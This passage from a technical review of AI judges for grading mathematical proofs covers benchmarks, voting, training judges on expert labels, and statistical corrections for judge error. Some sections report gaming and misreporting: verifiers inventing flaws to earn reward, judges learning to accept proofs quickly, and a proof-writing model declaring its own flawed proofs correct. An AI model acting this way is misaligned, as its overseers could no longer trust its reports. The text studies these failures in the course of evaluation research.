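The comparison used expert-graded school essays, answers about specialised biology, attempts by AI agents to order DNA and responses to harmful requests. The single rubric was the most accurate method overall. Metaprompting and prompt optimisation often added noise. Criteria decomposition was consistently worse than the simpler methods, though marking items separately sometimes helped small models or tasks with long lists of criteria.

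Even the simple method relied on specialist expertise, since doctoral-level biologists wrote the single rubric used for the biology answers, with up to 22 items per question. The more complex methods rearranged that expertise and added little to it. Prompt optimisation and the weights for decomposed criteria also relied on synthetic examples, which GPT-4.1 wrote and o4-mini graded before an expert looked them over. Tuning a judge on such examples can fit it to another model's standards. The result is therefore compatible with PRBench, where judges did well with separate criteria that professionals had written for each task.

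Dev and colleagues report that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline judges, but this mostly measures the benefit of a better model, because the baselines also used single-rubric prompts and ran on smaller or older models. The best judge did at least as well as human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost, but those graders weren't experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the 48 biology answers. The study also left out reasoning models, so a current judge might make better use of the longer procedures.

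### Ranking models and grading single proofs

Even a judge given a reference solution and grading guidelines may be much better at ranking models than at grading individual proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro both of these for each problem in IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind that is separate from ProofBench. Across 14 public models and systems, its average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal models, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

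Each point in these correlations is a model's average over 30 problems. If a judge's errors on single proofs were independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points out of 7, the error in such an average would have a standard deviation of only 0.37 points (2/√30). A constant bias wouldn't lower the correlation. The spread of the models' scores also raises it. On the advanced problems, experts gave 12 of the 14 systems less than 25% of the available points and gave the best one 65.7%. A judge that scores one outstanding system far above the others will have a high correlation even if it ranks the rest wrongly.

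On single proofs without any supporting material, the same Gemini model chose the right one of four grades only 44.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The best model, o3, scored 54.0%. This test, IMO-GradingBench, differs from the previous one both in grading proofs individually and in withholding the reference and guidelines, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. But Luong and colleagues found that even with all its material, ProofAutoGrader made mistakes on individual proofs, missing some high-level logical errors and grading some correct but unconventional proofs too harshly. They used experts for all their main proof results and recommend the automated judge as an addition to human checking.

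### Votes among judges

Repeated runs of one judge share its systematic errors, so an obvious next step is to combine different judges. Grayzel had three inexpensive open models grade the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. The models received a reference solution for each problem but no marking scheme. Experts had given 341 of the proofs a passing score, defined as at least 6 out of 7. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

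| Judge or rule | Flawed proofs passed (of 659) | Good proofs failed (of 341) | Leniency rate | Harshness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 | 9.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 | 18.2% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 | 27.8% | 4.7% |
| Pass if at least two judges pass | 107 | 30 | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Pass only if all three pass | 45 | 76 | 6.8% | 22.3% |

The majority vote was more lenient than DeepSeek alone. Requiring all three judges to agree let through the fewest flawed proofs but rejected more than a fifth of the good ones. d′, which measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad, is between 2.1 and 2.4 in all five rows. Voting therefore mostly changed how strict the judging was and did little to improve that separation. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, all three would have passed the same flawed proof only about 3 times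 instead of 45.

The same thing happened when Grayzel combined three runs of a single model, GPT-OSS, on a smaller sample. An individual run agreed with the experts on 85.1% of proofs on average, compared with 84.7% for a majority vote and 88.8% when all three runs had to pass a proof. The stricter rule helped because this judge was too lenient. Mahdavi and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from averaging repeated gradings by the same method. On the shortlist problems, however, averaging four different methods cut the error to 1.11, below the best single method's 1.19.

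The best rule depends on the proofs. Before grading the 600 proofs that he hadn't used for exploration, Grayzel predicted that the unanimous rule would agree with the experts most often. It tied with the majority vote at 87.3%, and DeepSeek alone reached 87.8%. On ProofBench, the unanimous rule wrongly rejected 39 of the 94 good proofs, and its kappa was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the majority vote. The order of the single judges also reversed, with Gemma moving from worst to best. A team that wants to keep flawed proofs out of a training set might accept losing that many good ones, but a team measuring how often a model succeeds probably shouldn't.

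Some of the remaining errors may be cases where the expert label is debatable. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 proofs on which the unanimous rule and the experts disagreed, without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the rule on 18. Many of its decisions depended on a technical point, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

### Choosing the scale

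Limiting the scores a judge can give can cause errors. In Grayzel's study, judges could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 flawed proofs that all three judges passed, 32 had an expert grade of 4 or 5. A judge that considered such a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 was a pass. Allowing scores of 4 and 5 might have prevented some of these errors, although a judge that overlooked the gap would still have passed the proof.

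The same four scores limit measured accuracy. Luong and colleagues calculate that a perfect judge using only these scores would still have a mean absolute error of 3.9% of the scale on IMO-GradingBench, or about 0.27 points, because the experts could use every whole number from 0 to 7.

A finer scale is most useful for comparing answers, as the selection test showed when the correct-or-incorrect judge failed. It doesn't by itself make a judge stricter or more lenient. In QEDBench, judges were too lenient with either two grades or six. Human graders may also struggle to use every level consistently. Mahdavi and colleagues had their experts use four grades on the shortlist problems because they expected eight to lead to more disagreement and much more work.

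The mean of five o3 runs ranked the ProofBench proofs better than the median did, but only 69.7% of the means were within one point of the experts' scores, compared with 77.7% of the medians. At least part of this gap arises because the mean can be a fraction. If the expert gives a proof 5 and the runs give 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7, the median of 6 is within one point but the mean of 6.2 is not. The mean is therefore better for ranking proofs, and the median for reproducing the experts' whole-number grades.

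## Training judges on expert labels

Training on expert labels can correct a judge that finds the flaw in a proof but passes it anyway, and it can teach a small model to find flaws it used to miss. But a trained judge learns from particular graders, problems and answers, and some of what it learns may not hold for others.

### Three ways to fit a judge

Every method starts with graded answers. Each example contains a task, one answer and the expert's grade, sometimes with a written critique.

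Supervised learning trains the model to reproduce what the expert wrote. Let x be the prompt, including the task and the answer, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be the tokens (word fragments) of the expert's critique and grade. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the expert's next token. Suppose an expert gives the faulty proof of uniform continuity 0.25, and the grade is the whole target. A model that gives that grade a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. When the target includes a long critique, most of the loss comes from the expert's wording, and the grade itself counts for little.

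Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own analysis and rewards the grade at the end. Training maximises the average reward R(g, e), where g is the judge's grade and e is the expert's. The simplest reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model grades the same answer several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

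If 3 of the judge's 10 attempts at grading an answer match the expert, those three have an advantage of +1.53 and the other seven have −0.65. Training makes the text of the three more likely and that of the seven less likely. If all ten attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that answer. Expert labels are therefore most useful for answers that the judge grades inconsistently.

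Soft prompt tuning leaves the model's weights alone. A language model turns each token of its prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Researchers place m extra vectors in front of the ordinary ones and adjust only these, usually with the supervised loss:

input = (p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ)

The vectors e₁ to eₙ represent the written prompt, and p₁ to pₘ are learned vectors, which needn't correspond to any words. With 32 learned vectors, training a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B means fitting about 131,000 numbers instead of 8 billion.

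### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of training on human labels. Thirteen graders spent four weeks marking 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. All the graders had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or been finalists in their country's selection for it. They briefly justified each verdict and could decline to grade a proof outside their expertise.

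Two people graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed 90.4% of the time. If their errors are independent, each grader is wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so clearer rules couldn't have prevented them. After the first few hundred proofs, graders also saw o4-mini's list of possible flaws, without a verdict. The researchers found no significant change in how often graders agreed with o4-mini, whereas Schroeder and colleagues did find such a change among crowdworkers.

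The researchers trained a judge by applying GRPO to R1-Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, using 1,733 of the graded proofs and ten attempts per proof. They tested it once, on 292 proofs of problems that weren't in the training set. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label. Giving every proof a failing verdict would have scored 64%.

| Judge | One grading | Majority of five |
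|---|---|---|
| Second human grader | 90.4 | – |
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.8 | 88.1 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, untrained | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4 | 60.8 |

This comparison isolates the effect of training, because the trained and untrained judges share the same base model and received the same kind of input. For single gradings, training closed about two-thirds of the gap between the untrained model and a second human (13.1 of 19.7 percentage points). The fraction is approximate because the human figure comes from all the double-graded proofs in the corpus rather than the 292 in the test.

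Training also made voting more useful. Taking the majority vote of five gradings added 4.3 points for the trained judge and 0.6 for the untrained judge. So the trained judge's remaining errors seem to vary from run to run, while the untrained judge mostly repeats its mistakes.

The test favours the trained judge because the test proofs come from the same competitions, six models and 13 graders as the training proofs. A judge could score higher by learning how strictly these graders treat omissions, or which model's style usually accompanies a wrong proof. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore tested the trained judge on 560 proofs of undergraduate problems from the Putnam, which they had almost entirely excluded from training. Training raised accuracy on these proofs only from 72.1% to 75.0%, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points on each figure. The trained judge had equalled o4-mini on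 the original test, but here it was almost 9 points behind.

A change in strictness could explain part of this. Most proofs in the original test were flawed, whereas most of the Putnam proofs were probably correct, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct about 83% of the time. A judge that had only become stricter would therefore do better on the original test and worse on the Putnam proofs. Only separate leniency and harshness rates could show whether that happened.

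The base model may have been trained on most of the problems and their official solutions, which are public. To estimate the effect of this contamination, the researchers gave the judges the official solutions. The trained judge's accuracy went from 83.8% to 83.1%, and the untrained model's from 70.7% to 75.4%. They conclude that knowing the solution matters little, but a judge that had memorised the solutions wouldn't gain from being given them, so the result doesn't rule out contamination. Contamination is a smaller problem for the comparison between the trained and untrained judges, because both come from the same base model.

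It is also possible that any further training on mathematics would have improved the judge, whatever the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) controls for this by putting a comparison model through the same training procedure on 19,200 problems, with a reward for the right final answer. Its main judge instead learns from proofs that the proof-checking program Lean has confirmed are correct. If the comparison model became an equally good judge, practice in solving problems would be enough to explain the improvement.

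### Cheaper labels

To reduce human labelling work, *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models to do most of the labelling. Three models produced a total of five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model. A combination was discarded if human agreement with the models' verdicts fell below a threshold, which rose to 90% by the third round. Of 30 combinations, 18 passed, with 94.3% agreement on average. The process produced 20,904 examples in under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours for full manual labelling.

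The table compares judges from both studies before and after training. The 8-billion-parameter judges appear to share the same base model.

| Training labels | Parameters | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,733, human | 8 billion | Open Proof Corpus | 70.7 | 83.8 |
| 1,733, human | 8 billion | Putnam proofs | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| 20,904, models with human checks | 8 billion | Open Proof Corpus | 70.8 | 75.7 |
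| 20,904, models with human checks | 8 billion | ProofBench | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| 20,904, models with human checks | 8 billion | Yang and colleagues' own | 71.6 | 76.8 |
| 20,904, models with human checks | 32 billion | Yang and colleagues' own | 72.5 | 82.4 |

On the Open Proof Corpus, the judge with a twelfth as many labels gained more than twice as much. Only that judge had trained on proofs from the corpus, so the comparison doesn't prove that human labels are better. The results suggest that training carries over to new collections of proofs, but that gains of 3 to 8 points are more typical there than 13.

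The larger judge scored 82.4% on Yang and colleagues' own test, while two of the three models that supplied its labels scored about 74.5%. It could outscore those two because its labels came only from proofs on which the models agreed, and those labels were more reliable than any one model's ordinary verdicts. However, a proof is wrongly labeled "correct" if all five verdicts miss a flaw, and the filter excludes proofs on which the models disagree, which would be the most useful for training the judge.

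### Right grade, wrong reason

A reward for matching the expert's grade says nothing about the reasoning behind it. Yang and colleagues describe how this can ruin a judge during training. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses gets rewarded half the time. Early in training their models tended to accept proofs, in short replies, while rejections ran longer because they had to locate a flaw. Standard GRPO gives each reply the same total weight, so if an acceptance has 100 tokens and a rejection has 1,000, each token of the acceptance counts ten times as much. Training therefore reinforced the habit of accepting quickly. Weighting all tokens equally had the opposite effect, and the judges began to ramble. The researchers settled on a mixture, where G is the number of attempts:

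weight per token = 0.6 / (G × length of the attempt) + 0.4 / total length of all attempts

Some replies also contained loops, repeated phrases or abrupt verdicts and still earned the reward when the verdict happened to be right. Once these appeared, the model often collapsed within 5 to 10 training steps. A second model now checks replies for these flaws and cancels the reward if it finds any.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, went further and checked whether the reasons were true. They were training a verifier to supply rewards for a model that writes proofs. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the first version of the reward was

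reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where "format" is 1 if the verifier listed the problems it found and gave a score, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 gets half the reward, and one that gives it 1 gets nothing.

Partial credit can push an unsure judge towards middling grades, which was already a fault of o3 on ProofBench. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect. Suppose the verifier assigns a proof a 40% chance of deserving 0, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 1. Its expected reward is 0.5 for answering 0 or 1, but 0.6 for answering 0.5, even though 0.5 is the least likely score.

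Shao and colleagues were concerned about a different weakness. The verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. So experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied its grade into the reward:

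reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's grade

A correct score with an invented flaw now earns little or nothing.

With the meta-verifier's check added, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the meta-verifier also measured the quality, and a verifier trained against it can learn to satisfy it without writing better analyses. The comparison tests the added check, not training on expert scores. The paper doesn't report how often the verifier's scores matched the experts', or how well the untrained model would have done.

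Judges invent or misplace flaws often enough to justify the effort. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 11 untrained models check 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The average share of flawed proofs rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if it was made for the right reasons.

### Training together with a stricter rule

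Kong and colleagues also trained a judge for proofs at this level, starting from the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B. They chose proofs on which repeated checks had given different verdicts and collected about 2,000 expert annotations. The experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, because the first error in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, determined the reward by comparing the judge's whole analysis with the expert's. Experts agreed with its comparisons 96.7% of the time.

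Most of the chosen proofs were flawed, and a judge that trains mainly on flawed proofs learns to reject proofs too often. To balance the set, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, then kept about 1,200 repairs that models such as GPT-5.5 accepted. Because models labeled these repairs, the judge can learn to miss the same flaws that GPT-5.5 misses.

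The finished system had an F1 score of 82.1 on held-out proofs, higher than GPT-5.5's score at its highest reasoning setting. On the 888 proofs, untrained Intern-S2 accepted 95.2% of the valid ones but rejected only 38.7% of the flawed ones. The harmonic mean of these two rates was 55.0%.

The improvement from 55.0 to 82.1 doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the finished system also grades each proof eight times and passes it only if all eight gradings pass it. This rule alone could account for much of the improvement. If the untrained model's eight gradings erred independently, it would reject 98% of flawed proofs and accept 67% of valid ones under the same rule, for a harmonic mean of about 80. Repeated runs share many of their errors, so the real figure could be quite different, but a trained judge should still be compared with an untrained one that uses the same voting rule.

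The test also provides little evidence of how well the judge would grade proofs for new problems. The judge was trained on proofs for the benchmark's own 245 problems, and the researchers say the test held back proofs rather than problems. A judge that has learned the usual mistakes on a problem is well suited to grading another model's attempt at it, which is what Kong and colleagues need for their benchmark. They would need to test the judge on other problems to show that it had become better at checking proofs in general.

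### Soft prompts and the habits of graders

The other studies in this section trained the whole model. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tuned soft prompts instead, on a much easier task. Their judges rated replies by online-shop chatbots from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The target was the rounded average of three people's ratings. The researchers used four open models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, training on 9,615 replies and testing on 1,941. Each combination of model and criterion had its own soft prompt of 32 learned vectors.

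Tuning raised agreement with the human ratings in all 12 combinations, and the tuned Qwen 3.5 9B beat GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three criteria. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B, Krippendorff's alpha for bias rose from −0.76 to 0.75, but an alpha that far below zero usually means the judge misunderstood the task. Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 for toxicity with a short rubric, partly because it read the scale backwards, and reversing its scores gave 0.39. Prompting it with the full guideline that the human raters had used gave 0.64 without any training. Tuning gave about 0.75, so a better prompt could provide most of the gain over the short rubric.

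The comparison holds the model fixed, and a control with random, untrained vectors did worse than tuning in nearly every case. However, the researchers tried two ways of initialising the vectors and, for each combination, reported whichever scored better on the test set, so the main results are slightly too high.

Janusko and colleagues also removed the written rubric and used only the learned vectors. The Qwen 9B judge agreed with the raters at least as well as before. The vectors had evidently encoded how the raters scored, including how they used the scale. Janusko and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such habits from an understanding of toxicity. A test on ToxiGen, a separate collection of toxic and harmless statements, suggests that the judges had learned some of both. Tuning improved agreement there for all four models, but Llama 3.1 8B reached an alpha of only 0.41.

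Experts' grading habits matter more on hard tasks, where experts follow different conventions. Under DeepSeek's rubric, a proof that cites a published result without proving it cannot receive full marks. QEDBench's specialists would often accept such a citation. A judge trained on labels that follow one convention will disagree with experts who follow the other, even when neither makes a mathematical mistake.

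### Prometheus and the problem of transfer

The first trained judges learned from other models rather than from experts. For Prometheus, an early example from 2023, developers had GPT-4 write instructions, answers, feedback and thousands of scoring criteria, then trained Llama 2 models on this data. Han and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.897 between the 13-billion-parameter version's scores and human graders' scores when the model was given a custom rubric.

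*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such judges worked outside the setting they were trained in. On Prometheus's own test, where the judge scores a single answer, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the labels, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4's. The next table shows the judges' accuracy at picking the better of two answers.

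| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.9 |

Much of Prometheus's failure came from the unfamiliar format of comparing two answers directly. When it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. The other three judges, which were trained on pairs, did fairly well on each other's tests but not on the two-part conversations of MT-Bench. All four trained judges did badly when the worse answer was more polished. On four sets of such pairs, none chose correctly more than 47% of the time, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

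GPT-4 is a far stronger model than the ones these judges were trained from, so comparing them with it doesn't isolate the effect of training. Two other results are more informative. Auto-J and Prometheus gave about the same results when asked about a particular quality, such as factual accuracy, as they did with their original prompts, so they had largely stopped responding to instructions. DeBERTa, a much smaller model that outputs only a category, scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test after training on the same data. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trained judges had become classifiers for one task.

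Later work is more encouraging but has limits. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on synthetic judging examples and found that it did about as well on general benchmarks as the developer's own instruction-tuned version. Learning to judge therefore needn't destroy other abilities, but this result doesn't show that the judging itself transfers. In *Self-Judge* (2024), judges trained on one model's answers generally also beat an untrained baseline when grading other models' answers, but their accuracy was measured against GPT-4's grades. The Putnam and ToxiGen results are stronger evidence because they use human labels, and both show that training helps less as the task differs more from the training data.

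### When the judge supplies the reward

Transfer is hardest when a judge's grades train another model, because the answers change in response to the judge. If the judge rewards only the answers it passes, and the model can't solve a problem, then every rewarded answer to that problem is one of the judge's mistakes. Training makes similar answers more common, so a leniency rate measured before training no longer applies. Even the untrained ProofGrader sometimes over-credited proofs that mirrored its marking scheme, and a model could learn to write such proofs.

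One precaution is to test the judge on the kind of answers it will grade. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a small model to prove theorems, compared possible graders on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems. It also tested them on solutions to 60 of its own training problems, but used Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the standard there, so the second test can't reveal any flaw that Gemini missed.

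DeepSeek's researchers saw their proof-writing model overclaim. When they asked it to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They responded by making honesty part of the reward:

reward = format × (0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × score of the self-assessment)

The self-assessment is scored the same way as a verifier's analysis. A model that writes a worthless proof can score 0.24 if its self-assessment rates the proof as worthless, but it scores zero if its self-assessment rates the proof as perfect.

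Shao and colleagues also kept retraining the verifier on the new model's proofs. Experts labelled these at first, but in the last two rounds the verifier and meta-verifier did all the labelling, checking each proof many times. A proof got the lowest score from any check if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that score, and it got a 1 if no check found a genuine flaw. They say these labels agreed well with expert judgments, though they give no figure. But if every check misses a flaw, the flawed proof becomes a training example of a perfect one, and a model that trains against the verifier is likely to produce such flaws.

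Expert grading of the final model suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. Mathematicians who read its proofs found that, given a great deal of computing time, it fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. The proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, and when a solution was incomplete, the model usually identified the genuine gaps itself. DeepSeek's claim that the model beats GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 further problems is weaker evidence, because the grades came from the verifier used to train the model.

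## Using a judge whose errors are known

An evaluator who knows a judge's leniency and harshness rates can work out how far its scores are off, and can often correct them. Call the model under evaluation the solver, and let p be the share of its answers that experts would pass. The judge passes good answers at a rate of 1 − h, where h is its harshness rate, and flawed answers at a rate of l, its leniency rate. The pass rate it reports is therefore

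observed rate = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)l

QEDBench's figures for GPT-5.2 Pro imply an l of 0.38 and an h of about 0.09. As an illustration, the table applies these rates to hypothetical solvers and assumes the rates are the same for every solver.

| Solver's true pass rate | Rate the judge reports | Flawed share of the answers the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 100% |
| 30% | 54% | 49% |
| 60% | 70% | 22% |
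| 81% | 81% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 4% |
| 100% | 91% | 0% |

The solvers at 30% and 90% are 60 points apart, but their scores from the judge are about 32 points apart. Every difference shrinks by the same factor, 1 − h − l, which is 0.53 here. The solvers stay in the right order, but a real improvement of 10 points appears as about 5, and detecting it takes roughly three to five times as many answers as it would with perfect grading.

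The two kinds of error cancel at a true pass rate of l / (l + h), or 81%. A judge overrates solvers below this level and underrates those above it (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*), so even a lenient judge scores the best solvers too low.

The last column matters to anyone who uses the judge to pick individual answers, for example to build a training set. Of the proofs the judge passes, 96% are sound if they come from the solver whose proofs are sound 90% of the time, but only about half are if they come from the solver whose proofs are sound 30% of the time. Correcting the average score doesn't help here, because it doesn't identify the flawed proofs.

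### Correcting the score

Collecting the terms in p gives observed rate = l + p(1 − h − l), so

p = (observed rate − l) / (1 − h − l)

For the solver that appeared to pass 54% of the time, the corrected rate is (0.54 − 0.38) / 0.53, or 30%. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. Jain and colleagues' regression for the programming comments uses the same equation. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary from the National University of Singapore, estimates the expert labeling for that regression at about 200 person-hours.

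The correction becomes unreliable as l + h approaches 1. At exactly 1, the judge passes good and flawed answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about the solver and the formula divides by zero. Im's customer-service judge had a leniency rate of about 92% and a harshness rate of about 3%, which sum to about 0.95. The denominator is then about 0.05, so an error of 1 point in the observed rate becomes about 20 points in the corrected one. The formula can also give impossible rates. If GPT-5.2 Pro passed 35% of a solver's proofs, the corrected rate would be −6%, which could be due to chance or a sign that l is lower for that solver.

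Evaluators never know l and h exactly, because they estimate them from a validation set. If the judge has graded n of the solver's answers, and the validation set has m₀ flawed answers and m₁ good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × l(1 − l)/m₀ + p² × h(1 − h)/m₁] / (1 − h − l)²

where o is the observed rate. Lee and colleagues build their confidence interval on this formula, with small adjustments to the counts.

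Suppose GPT-5.2 Pro grades 1,000 proofs by the 30% solver, and its error rates are estimated from 100 flawed and 100 good proofs. The 95% interval is then about 30% ± 14 points. Treating l and h as exact would give ± 6 points. Having the judge grade more proofs would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave ± 13 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 flawed proofs, so using 160 flawed and 40 good proofs instead would narrow the interval to just under ± 13 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten proofs of each kind and then deciding how to divide the rest.

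If the experts had instead graded 200 of the solver's own proofs, they would have estimated its pass rate to within about 6 points without a judge. Measuring l and h to evaluate a single solver with this judge therefore wastes expert time. Measuring them is worthwhile when the same two rates can be used for many solvers.

### When error rates differ between solvers

Reusing the rates is risky because a judge may miss one solver's flaws more often than another's. Suppose two solvers, A and B, each have a true pass rate of 60%, but the judge passes 30% of A's flawed proofs and 46% of B's, perhaps because B writes more polished prose. With h at 0.09 for both, the judge passes 67% of A's proofs and 73% of B's overall. Correcting both scores with the average leniency rate of 0.38 gives 54% for A and 66% for B. The correction widens the gap between two equally good solvers from 6 points to 12.

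*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this always happens when two solvers share a correction that doesn't fit them both. The mismatch is divided by 1 − h − l, so a worse judge produces a larger bias. Fiedler calls this divisor J, after Youden's index, a standard measure of a diagnostic test's accuracy, and recommends reporting it separately for each solver.

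The main example uses MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known correct answers, so it doesn't depend on disputed expert labels. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
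| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, were far worse at grading Gemma 3's answers. Favouritism towards their own model family can't be the main reason, since Mistral Large shows nearly the same pattern as Gemma 4. Using a shared correction in biology made the better solver appear worse, with high confidence.

The same thing can happen in less extreme conditions. Fiedler simulated two solvers whose true pass rates were 5 points apart and set J to 0.3 for the first. When J for the second reached 0.6, the shared correction gave results further from the truth than the raw scores.

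One safeguard is to estimate J for each solver and check whether the difference could be due to chance, but with a small sample this check will often miss a real difference. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero but also differences large enough to matter. The check also requires expert labels for every solver, so reuse saves much less labeling.

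### Prediction-powered inference

If experts have to grade some of each solver's answers anyway, there is a way to use those grades without estimating l and h at all. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average on many answers and corrects it by the judge's average error on the few that experts have also graded:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) on the labelled answers

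Suppose GPT-5.2 Pro passes 54% of 1,000 proofs by a solver, and experts grade a random 100 others by the same solver. The experts pass 31 of those 100 and the judge passes 56, so the judge's pass rate is 25 points too high. Subtracting 25 points from 54% gives an estimate of 29% for the solver's pass rate under expert grading. This estimate is right on average however lenient the judge is, because the same leniency raises both the 54% and the 25 points, and the subtraction cancels it.

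Removing the bias doesn't make the estimate precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the variance of the estimate as

variance of the judge's grades / N + variance of (judge's grade − expert's grade) / n

for N unlabelled and n labelled answers. With GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates and a solver at 30%, the 95% margin is close to 10 points. The experts' 100 grades alone would have given 9 points, so adding 1,000 judge grades has made the estimate slightly worse.

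A weighted version, often called PPI++, prevents this by relying less on a poor judge:

estimate = experts' pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

The judge has no influence when λ is 0, and the result is the original estimate when λ is 1. The best λ depends on how strongly the judge's grades vary with the experts'. In this example it is about 0.4, which gives 31% + 0.4 × (54% − 56%), or about 30%, with a margin of 8 points.

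Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit as the number of expert labels that would give the same precision without a judge. With unlimited judge grades, each expert label is worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. For GPT-5.2 Pro and the 30% solver, r² is about 0.24, so 100 expert labels do the work of at most 131. That is a modest return from the best judge in QEDBench.

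They also prove a general limit. If the judge agrees with experts no more often than the solver produces good answers, and both rates are at least 50%, r² can't exceed 0.5. Each expert label is then worth at most two labels used without the judge, however many answers the judge grades. No other unbiased method that uses the same kind of data can do better. The limit would apply if GPT-5.2 Pro judged a solver with a true pass rate of 90%, because it would agree with experts on about 88% of the solver's proofs. In experiments with MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, the gain exceeded twofold only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the gain stayed below twofold when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model.

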